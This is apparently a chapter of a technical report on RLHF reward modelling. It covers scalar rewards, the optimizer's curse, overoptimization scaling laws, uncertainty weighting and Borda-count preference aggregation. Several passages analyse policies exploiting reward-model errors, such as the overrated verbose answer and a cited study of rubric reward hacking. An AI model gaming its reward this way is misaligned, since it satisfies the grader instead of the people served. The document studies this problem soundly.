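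Some developers do collect graded labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open-weight language models, uses data in which each response has a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and each pair has a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far superior) to 6 (the second is). NVIDIA used these grades to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. The training was itself reinforcement learning, with the reward

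$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |h_1-h_1^*| - |h_2-h_2^*| - |k-k^*|.$$

Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $k$ are the predicted helpfulness and ranking scores, the starred values are the recorded ones, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format.

Rewarding a model for minimizing the absolute error between its predicted rating and a person's rating keeps the strength of a preference, but still gives the model no reason to report a spread of opinion. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so if 60% of people would rate a response 2 and 40% would rate it 5, the model gets the highest expected reward by answering 2 every time.

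The row also doesn't record who made the judgment. Developers can match judgments to raters later if whoever collected the data kept the logs. Otherwise, they may see that votes split, but not whether the same people took the same side each time. The RLHF section of *Nemotron 3 Nano* does not mention annotators' identities. Confidence is easier to preserve with AI judges, since developers can ask for a confidence score with each judgment, as Hahami and colleagues suggest.

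### One reward model out of many

Next, training finds a single set of weights that fits the labels. The full posterior would require dividing by the total probability of the data,

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

an integral over every possible setting of a network's weights. No formula solves it for a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar note that the early Bayesian methods, which learned from demonstrations, also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-made features and that the number of states is finite. Learning from comparisons avoids those methods' costly search for the best behaviour under each candidate reward, because the probability of a choice depends only on the two responses' scores. The integral remains.

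An ensemble of reward models is the obvious way to approximate reward uncertainty, but it takes a lot of memory and computation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that policy training with an ensemble must hold several reward models in memory. Ensembles that share one large network and differ only in small add-on modules save memory, but every module still has to score every response.

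Each training step in *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses 128 prompts with 16 responses each. Comparing all pairs of responses would take 120 calls to the reward model per prompt. NVIDIA considered this too much computation, so it arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 calls per prompt and 2,048 per step. In each call, a 235-billion-parameter model reasons about two responses. An ensemble of five such models would need 10,240 calls per step. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for multi-step tasks, calls this kind of reward computation a primary bottleneck even without an ensemble.

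Unlike a missing label, a missing ensemble can be supplied later by anyone who still has the preference data. A cheaper estimate is available without training any further reward models. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector $e$, its last-layer embedding, and multiplies this by learned weights to get one number. Zhang and colleagues compute an uncertainty from the same vector,

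$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

where the matrix $M$ summarizes the embeddings of all the responses in the preference data and $b$ sets the scale. $U$ is small for responses like those in the data and large for unfamiliar ones. Someone who downloads only the reward model's weights cannot compute it, because $M$ requires the data. The derivation also assumes an infinitely wide network, and $U$ measures unfamiliarity, so it would not reveal that half the raters disliked a familiar kind of answer.

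### Adding up the graders

Reward models trained on preferences are now only one source of reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for example by running code against tests. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, which a language model usually grades. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining them:

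$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. Negative weights mark faults. If "states the filing deadline" has weight 3 and "invents a deduction" has weight −2, an answer that does both scores 0.6 and an answer that does neither scores 0.4.

Outputs with different strengths can get the same total score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains systems to write research reports, adds four scores with fixed weights: 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for the use of search. A report with perfect rubric and format scores but zero for citations and search gets 0.7. So does a report that scores 0.4 on the rubric and 1 on everything else. The four scores can't be recovered from the total, but they exist before they are added, and saving them takes almost no extra work.

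Rubric scoring can also erase the difference between a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99. The baseline in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a language model's answer on each criterion to a yes or no, however close the call. The alternative is a calibrated classifier that uses the judge model's internal state to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. Summing well-calibrated probabilities gives the expected reward, which is enough for a system that only maximizes that value, but the sum still hides how much the reward could vary. With ten equally weighted criteria, a response with a probability of 0.5 on each gets the same score as one that is certain to meet five and fail the other five.

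Disagreement about what to grade can disappear even earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models independently generate criteria, and a second stage merges them into one checklist. Developers could save the original criteria to see which ones came from only one model.

### Why the training algorithm takes one number

Almost all the losses so far are matters of cost or habit. The next one comes from the mathematics of policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). These methods improve the policy by following the gradient of its average reward:

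$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The reward determines how far to go in that direction, so a distribution over rewards must be reduced to a single number before it can be used in the formula.

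In practice, the algorithms replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a response is than expected. GRPO draws $N$ responses to a prompt, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, write its objective as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_i\Big], \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}.$$

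The ratio $\rho_i$ is the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is that response's share of the KL penalty. The group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation $s$. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely, but clipping removes any further gain once $\rho_i$ passes $1+\epsilon$. PPO computes its advantages using a separate network that predicts the expected reward, so each token (a word or piece of a word) can have a different weight, but each weight is still one number.

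Training needs a single number only at the last step, when the model is updated. Developers can compute that number from an ensemble, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, or shrink unreliable scores toward the average without changing how the update runs. The need for one number therefore explains why a distribution must be reduced to a score, but not why so many pipelines never estimate a distribution.

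### Four scores, one signal

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each response's score to remove the arbitrary zero point that each prompt has when scores are learned from comparisons. It then divides by the group's standard deviation to keep updates a similar size across prompts and graders. But the division also removes information about how large the gaps between responses were, and neither step accounts for how reliable the scores are.

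Consider two prompts with four replies each. The scores for the first prompt have a standard error of 0.5, and those for the second have a standard error of 0.1:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt: score | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| First prompt: advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Second prompt: score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Second prompt: advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

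The mean for the second prompt is 4, and the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their squares average 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24, and dividing the deviations by it gives the advantages. The deviations and standard deviation for the first prompt are both a hundred times smaller, so the two prompts produce the same training signal. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, reply 4 has about a 53% chance of being truly better than reply 1 for the first prompt, and is almost certainly better for the second.

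Recording the strength of preferences would not help here. Suppose a dataset had kept the 51% and the 99%, and the reward model had learned the correct leads of 0.04 and 4.6. In a group of two responses, GRPO would turn either lead into the same advantages, 1 for the higher-scoring response and −1 for the other.

Many such updates partly cancel if the errors are random, but not if the reward model makes the same mistake about every long answer. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A short, useful answer scored 8.0. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords, which was hard for the reward model to judge, scored 20.0. The group mean was 9.0, so the good answer got an advantage of −0.15 and the long one got +1.66. No advantage can exceed √3, or about 1.73, in a group of four, so the least reliable score produced nearly the largest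 advantage possible. The other two scores must have added up to about 8, so without the outlier the mean would have been about 5.3, well below the good answer's score. This single illustrative case shows how the distortion arises but not how often.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related loss in pipelines that add several rewards together before rescaling. Suppose a group has two responses, each of which can earn one point for a correct answer and another for the right format. Total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2, although the better response met one requirement in the first case and both in the second. The paper notes that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 skip the division by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages for 0 and 2 twice as large as those for 0 and 1. In the paper's tool-use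 experiments, however, models trained with Dr. GRPO gained in correctness but failed to learn the required format.

Skipping the division preserves the size of a gap, but a large gap isn't necessarily reliable. It would help in the table above, where the small gap is also the unreliable one, but in Pan and colleagues' example it would give the long answer an advantage of 11 and the good one −1. Liu's team instead rescales each reward separately and then adds the results, which trained better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. That method also ignores reliability, since a grader whose scores barely differ counts as much as one whose scores differ widely.

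If developers save the raw scores, they can recover what rescaling removed and recompute the advantages however they like. They still have to retrain any policy already trained on the old advantages.

### What developers report

For tasks that a program can check, developers often use a reward of 0 or 1. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) rewards a software fix according to whether it passes the tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a programming contest entry a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct program gets the same reward as an empty file. *AgentOmnia* converts even rubric grades to 0 or 1.

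For tasks that need judgment, language models that reason about a response are replacing reward models that output only a score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional scalar reward models. The policy grades responses against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference, and the resulting win rate is the reward. Excess length lowers a "confidence score" that feeds into the win rate, so "confidence" here refers to a penalty on long answers, not doubt about the grade.

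Other developers mix several types of grader. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), blends rules, reward models that score the outcome, and generative reward models to balance their strengths and weaknesses. The developers found generative models harder to exploit but noted that their scores tend to vary more.

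*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives the most detailed account of how the scores are combined. Each response is compared with its two neighbours in the circle, and its base reward is the average of the two helpfulness scores it receives. A response that scored 4 and 2 therefore gets the same base reward as one that scored 3 twice. Averaging discards the difference between the two scores, which partly reflects the different opponents but also indicates how stable the grade is, without any extra grading. The reward model's ranking score, which says how much better one response is, is used only when the two responses being compared tie on helpfulness. The pipeline then adjusts the reward for the length of the reasoning and of the answer, by less than half a point each, and passes the total to GRPO.

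NVIDIA's later models follow the same general approach. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) trains on tasks from mathematics to safety in one stage, with 16 responses per prompt. For chat, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* replaces the circle of comparisons with comparisons against one fixed response from another model, Gemma 4. It also replaces each response's overall score with separate scores for each rubric item, but uses only their mean as the evaluation.

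A single number also simplifies the rest of the pipeline. Developers can plot it during training, compare two runs, and trace a strange response back to the score that reinforced it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* removes prompts that the starting model always answers correctly, sorts the rest by pass rate, and gives a bonus to the shortest response in a group if its score reaches the 80th percentile. If each response had a distribution of possible rewards instead of one score, developers would have to decide whether to rank responses by their mean, their worst plausible reward or something else before applying the last rule.

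The effort of implementing uncertainty estimates explains only part of why pipelines leave them out, since Sun and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines of code to make a standard reward model output a spread. A better reason for caution is that the spread may be wrong. Hahami and colleagues stress that a variance is useful only if it tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty, and checking that takes more work than computing the variance.

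The post-training section of *DeepSeek-V4*, the reinforcement learning sections of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* and the RLHF section of *Nemotron 3 Nano* describe no step in which uncertainty about a reward changes the training signal, and they do not say whether the developers tried one. *Nemotron 3 Super* does use the policy's uncertainty about its next action, by concentrating part of its training on the turns of a task where that uncertainty is high, but the reward for each action is still one number.

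## How optimization exploits errors in a single score

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a single score doesn't show which. The more responses a system chooses among, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model greatly overrates.

### The optimizer's curse

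Suppose 16 responses all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of them is too high. With $f$ for the density of one score, $F$ for the probability that a score falls below $v$, and $n=16$, the expected top score is

$$\int v\; n\,F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\,dv \approx 1.77.$$

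The system picks a response that seems to be worth 1.77, on average, and gets 0.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that requires only unbiased estimates. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate $\tilde v$, and $i'$ the option with the highest true value $v$. The estimate for $i^*$ is at least as high as the one for $i'$, and its true value is no higher, so

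$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The right side averages zero because the true values alone determine $i'$ and its estimate is unbiased. The left side, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

With errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.56 for two equally good options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options spaced one point apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give an expected disappointment of 0.54, correcting the 0.22 in their original paper, and a 73% chance of choosing the best option. With options three points apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chance of choosing the best is 98%. Errors that all the options share matter less, because they don't change which option scores highest.

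*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the curse makes the forecast wrong but not necessarily the choice. If all 16 responses are equally good, the most overrated one is still as good as any other. The choice gets worse when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a number of coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The other nine labels can be wrong by about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so picking the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than picking the one labeled 50.

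### What a posterior mean would repair

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose by posterior mean. If the prior and the errors are both normal and the prior mean is 0, this means multiplying each estimate by the factor that reduced reply B's raw score from 1.2 to 0.24: the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and error variances. With a prior variance of 1, it can reverse a ranking:

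| | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Error variance | 0.25 | 2 |
| Factor | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Posterior mean | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If all the errors have the same variance, the posterior mean shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose the true rewards of the 16 responses have variance 1, as the prior assumes, and the errors also have variance 1. The top raw score is then 2.50 on average, while the true reward of that response is 1.25 on average. Using the posterior mean corrects this overestimate, but best-of-n still picks the same response.

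Shrinking every score by the same factor can still affect training with a KL penalty. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by the penalty's coefficient, β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. GRPO removes this effect because its rescaling cancels any common factor.

Part of the harm from single scores therefore comes from never computing a distribution. The standard score is a maximum-likelihood fit. A correct posterior mean is also one number per response, but it would have ranked C above D. Averaging the distribution loses only information about how far the true reward may lie from the mean. The standard deviation is 0.45 for C and 0.82 for D, a difference that matters to a developer who wants to avoid bad outcomes as well as raise the average.

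The remedy needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get one. Language model developers could fit a prior to the rewards of ordinary responses, but that prior may be wrong for the unusual responses that training produces.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimization continues against an imperfect reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true human judgment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back 10% of the pairs for testing. Finally, they optimized a policy against each smaller model,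 using either best-of-n or PPO.

The learned reward kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score's gain followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models, and a larger $b$ means the gain erodes faster. The gain from best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit made after seeing all the data.

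Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did only slightly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The optimizer's curse in its simplest form cannot explain the fall in true reward. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward is the score times a fixed factor, so it rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

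The average true reward can also fall as the score rises when some scores are less reliable than others, even if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error variance is 0.25 for half of the responses and 9 for the other half. Among responses that score 2, 41% come from the reliable half, and the average true reward is 0.78. Among responses that score 4, only 1% come from the reliable half, and the average true reward is 0.43. This average rises again only at still higher scores. A developer who knew each response's error variance could multiply scores by 0.8 in the reliable half and 0.1 in the other. The expected true reward would then always rise with the corrected score.

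### What later work changed

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement learning curve fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as that curve, so the evidence for the curve's logarithmic term is weak.

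Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a policy with a KL budget of $K$, trained on $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit on data follows from the mathematics of the optimizer's curse. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean. The comparisons contain no information about any other response.

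They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The rule still needs testing in full reinforcement learning, because the gold model labelled all the data in advance and the tests selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy.

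In their proof, the score is the correct posterior mean, which heavy selection cannot exploit, so a larger budget can stop helping but never lowers the expected true reward. The drop in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a score that differs from the correct posterior mean.

### Weighting scores by their reliability

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) studies the chance that training produces a policy no better than the starting one, which it calls the risk. The researchers first compared ten reward models that shared one network and differed only in their final layer. On a scale of 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response had a median between 3.8 and 5.1 in each of four test sets. Much of this variance came from differences in the models' zero points, which cancel when one response's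 score is subtracted from another's. The variance of the gap between two responses' scores had a median between 0.01 and 1.4.

A three-option example shows why it matters that some reward estimates are less reliable than others. The starting policy picks each option equally often, and the option with the lowest true reward has the noisiest estimate. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of estimates and optimized a policy for each. Policies optimized without variance information had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy. Using variance information reduced that chance to about 0.15%, an approximate figure because it corresponds to only one or two cases in 1,000.

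As Gopalan explains in the talk *Towards Reliable Alignment*, the language model should not move too far in directions where the reward model is unsure. The method limits $\delta^\top \Sigma\,\delta$, where δ is the change in each response's probability and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reward errors. For one prompt with independent errors, the resulting change is

$$\delta(y) \propto \frac{R(y)-c}{\sigma^2(y)},$$

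where $R(y)$ is the estimated reward, $\sigma^2(y)$ is its error variance, and $c$ makes the changes add up to zero. An example with invented numbers compares this with an ordinary update, which limits the sum of squared changes:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Error variance | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary update (direction) | +1.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 |
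| Weighted update (direction) | +0.16 | −2.08 | +1.92 |

The ordinary update moves probability to option 1, whose high score is unreliable. The weighted update mostly moves probability from option 2 to option 3, two options whose estimates are good enough to tell which is better.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that weighting by Σ gives the lowest risk of any limit of the form $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. They assume normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, a known Σ, and a change so small that no response's probability reaches zero. The zero mean is a strong assumption, because if every reward model in an ensemble overrates long answers by the same amount, their disagreement won't reflect that error.

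In simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, the weighted update had a risk of 5–7%, compared with 16–19% for the ordinary update. It had no advantage when all error variances were equal, and poor variance estimates could make it worse than ignoring uncertainty. In one test, ignoring uncertainty gave a risk of 3.4%, while estimating the variances from only three reward models gave 5.2%.

Some of the benefit may come from a correction that a posterior mean would already make. When the error variance is much larger than the prior variance, the posterior mean's shrinkage factor is nearly proportional to one over the error variance, which is the weight this method uses. The experiments did not compare the method with posterior means, so they can't show how much it adds beyond this correction.

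For the language-model test, the researchers trained 20 reward models on about 9,200 human comparisons. Each run used one of them as the reward and the other 19 to estimate its variance, while a separate reward model served as the true reward. The table gives the share of runs in which PPO left the policy no better than at the start:

| Limit on KL divergence | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
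| Pythia-1.4B, weighted scores | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, weighted scores | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

When the researchers instead subtracted a tenth of the variance from each score, the risk barely changed. The result for Qwen is large, but the reward models predicted only 58.6% of held-out human choices on average, so there was a lot of error to avoid. The paper also gives the number of Qwen samples as 20 in the text but 60 to 69 in a table. The theorem does not cover these runs, so they are evidence that the practical method works but don't test the guarantee. A whole response has such a tiny probability that the change the theorem permits would be too small for a computer to represent, so the researchers used weighted scores with PPO's usual KL penalty.

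*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), a related paper by the same researchers, also measured average reward. It compared 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each of seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. The variance of true reward across policies was 2.5 to 9 times smaller with the variance-aware method, but the average did not differ significantly in any pairing. In six of the seven, another language model gave a range of scores for each response, and the paper defined the midpoint as the true reward, which guaranteed that the errors would average zero. The lower variance is useful to a developer who will train only one policy and needs to avoid a bad one.

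### Limiting the damage without measuring uncertainty

Developers can also limit overoptimization without estimating uncertainty, by adding a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is usually more reliable. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, in that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

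A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it penalizes moves toward replies with reliable and unreliable scores equally. If the reference model writes replies A and B equally often and B scores higher, a larger β weakens the trained policy's preference for B but never puts A ahead, however uncertain B's score is. Developers also have to know where to stop. Gao's team could see where the true score peaked because they had a gold model, but in practice people would have to keep judging the policy's output during training. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that sets the limit based on the amount of data, which is a rough measure of uncertainty.

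Developers can address the errors more directly by collecting judgments of the policy's latest responses, retraining the reward model and continuing. The new labels can correct mistakes that a variance estimate would miss because every member of the ensemble shares them, such as overrating long answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under those assumptions, $k$ rounds multiply the highest achievable gain by $k$, which is probably too optimistic because later rounds should have less left to improve.

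In their formula, new rounds leave $a$ unchanged, so the loss from ordinary noise remains. The policy can also exploit new errors between rounds, before anyone has judged the responses that contain them. People can judge only a small fraction of what a policy writes, so developers have to choose which responses to label, and scores alone don't show where a new judgment would change the estimate most.

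## How disagreement between people is merged into one score

A score can misrepresent people's judgments even if none of the judgments is mistaken. When raters want different things and the reward model has no record of who they are, fitting a Bradley-Terry model combines their judgments by the Borda count.

### The Borda count

Suppose a prompt has $K$ possible responses, and $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of judgments that favour $y$ over $y'$. The Borda count of $y$ is its average share against all the responses,

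$$B(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'} p(y \succ y'),$$

where the comparison of $y$ with itself counts as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses in exactly this order, so $\hat r(y) > \hat r(y')$ if and only if $B(y) > B(y')$. They assume unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any reward.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the minimum of the training loss, a small change in $\hat r(y)$ makes no difference to the loss, which requires

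$$B(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big).$$

The right side is the average share that the reward model predicts for $y$. It is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929, in a paper on ranking tournament players.

Real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters, so they only approximate this ranking. The same survey describes a proof that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank response A below response B even though every rater prefers A.

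### A strong minority and a weak majority

The college-admissions chatbot shows what this rule can do. Suppose 20% of its users are poor enough to need the grant information, and users place these values, or utilities, on each answer:

| | 80% of users | 20% of users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Withhold it | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

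Giving the information has the higher average utility, but 80% of the votes favor withholding it. A Bradley-Terry model therefore scores withholding higher by log 4, or 1.39 points. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, a policy trained with β = 1 withholds the information four times as often as it gives it. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about a million to one. The result would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to the poorer users, because they would still cast only 20% of the votes.

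Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with another formula for the Borda count. The formula replaces each person's utility for a response with that response's percentile in the person's own ranking, and averages the percentiles across people. The top response gets the same percentile whether the person slightly prefers it or depends on it.

Comparisons partly reflect how strongly people prefer an option if people choose inconsistently when they care little. Suppose each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with the utilities in the table. The 80% would then choose the information 27% of the time, since it is only one point worse for them, and the 20% would almost always choose it. The information would win 42% of comparisons overall, so training would still favour withholding it.

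The Borda count is not simple majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues use three responses to show this:

| | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Response Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Response R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

P has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. Q still gets the highest reward, because 90% of raters prefer it to R. Without R in the dataset, P would come first.

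The relative ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the raters saw. This matters in practice because language models often write the same answer in many wordings, and each near-copy adds comparisons. The social choice survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, though developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

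Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. According to the survey, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. This can change which response training favours. P, for example, would now come first, with two wins. In the aid example, however, majority labels would erase all of the poorer users' votes.

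Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the table, the 60% who like P best also prefer Q to R. If just over a sixth of them claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's count would fall below P's and P would win. They would need to know which responses were competing, which ordinary raters seldom do, but an organized group might find out.

### When comparisons reveal average utility

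Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses by average utility when people's deviations from that average meet certain conditions. A deviation is a person's utility for a response minus the average utility of that response. Deviations must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The distribution must also ensure that a response with higher average utility gets more than half of the votes, however small its lead. Normally distributed noise around shared tastes meets these conditions. The aid example does not, because the deviations are −2 and +8 for giving the information, but +0.2 and −0.8 for withholding it.

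Replies A and B can also fail the conditions if B's wide spread comes from half of the raters valuing it at 3.2 and half at −0.8. B then has the higher average, but each reply gets half the votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to only these two replies would score them equally.

No algorithm can solve this problem with the same data. If the information were worth 2 to the poorer users instead of 10, its average utility would be 0.4, and withholding it would be the better choice. But every vote would stay the same, so a method that uses only the votes must return the same ranking in both cases and be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of populations and unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends it to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the rewards, as long as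 there are at least two types of user and the data do not identify each user's type.

More data of the same kind does not reduce this uncertainty. A hundred comparisons would estimate the 20% share with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a million would reduce that to 0.04. Neither sample would show whether the information is worth 10 or 2. The members of an ensemble trained on the million comparisons would agree almost perfectly on the 1.39-point gap, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the uncertainty.

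Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta[u(y)-u(y')])$, where η measures how reliably people choose. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

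$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

For η = 5 this bound is 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable average. When η is large, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice the bound, and a limit on KL divergence can make that worst case grow exponentially with η.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the bound when η is large. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time, without fitting a reward. In the aid example, the resulting policy would still withhold the information, because most users prefer that. The bounds describe the worst possible population and don't estimate the loss in an ordinary one.

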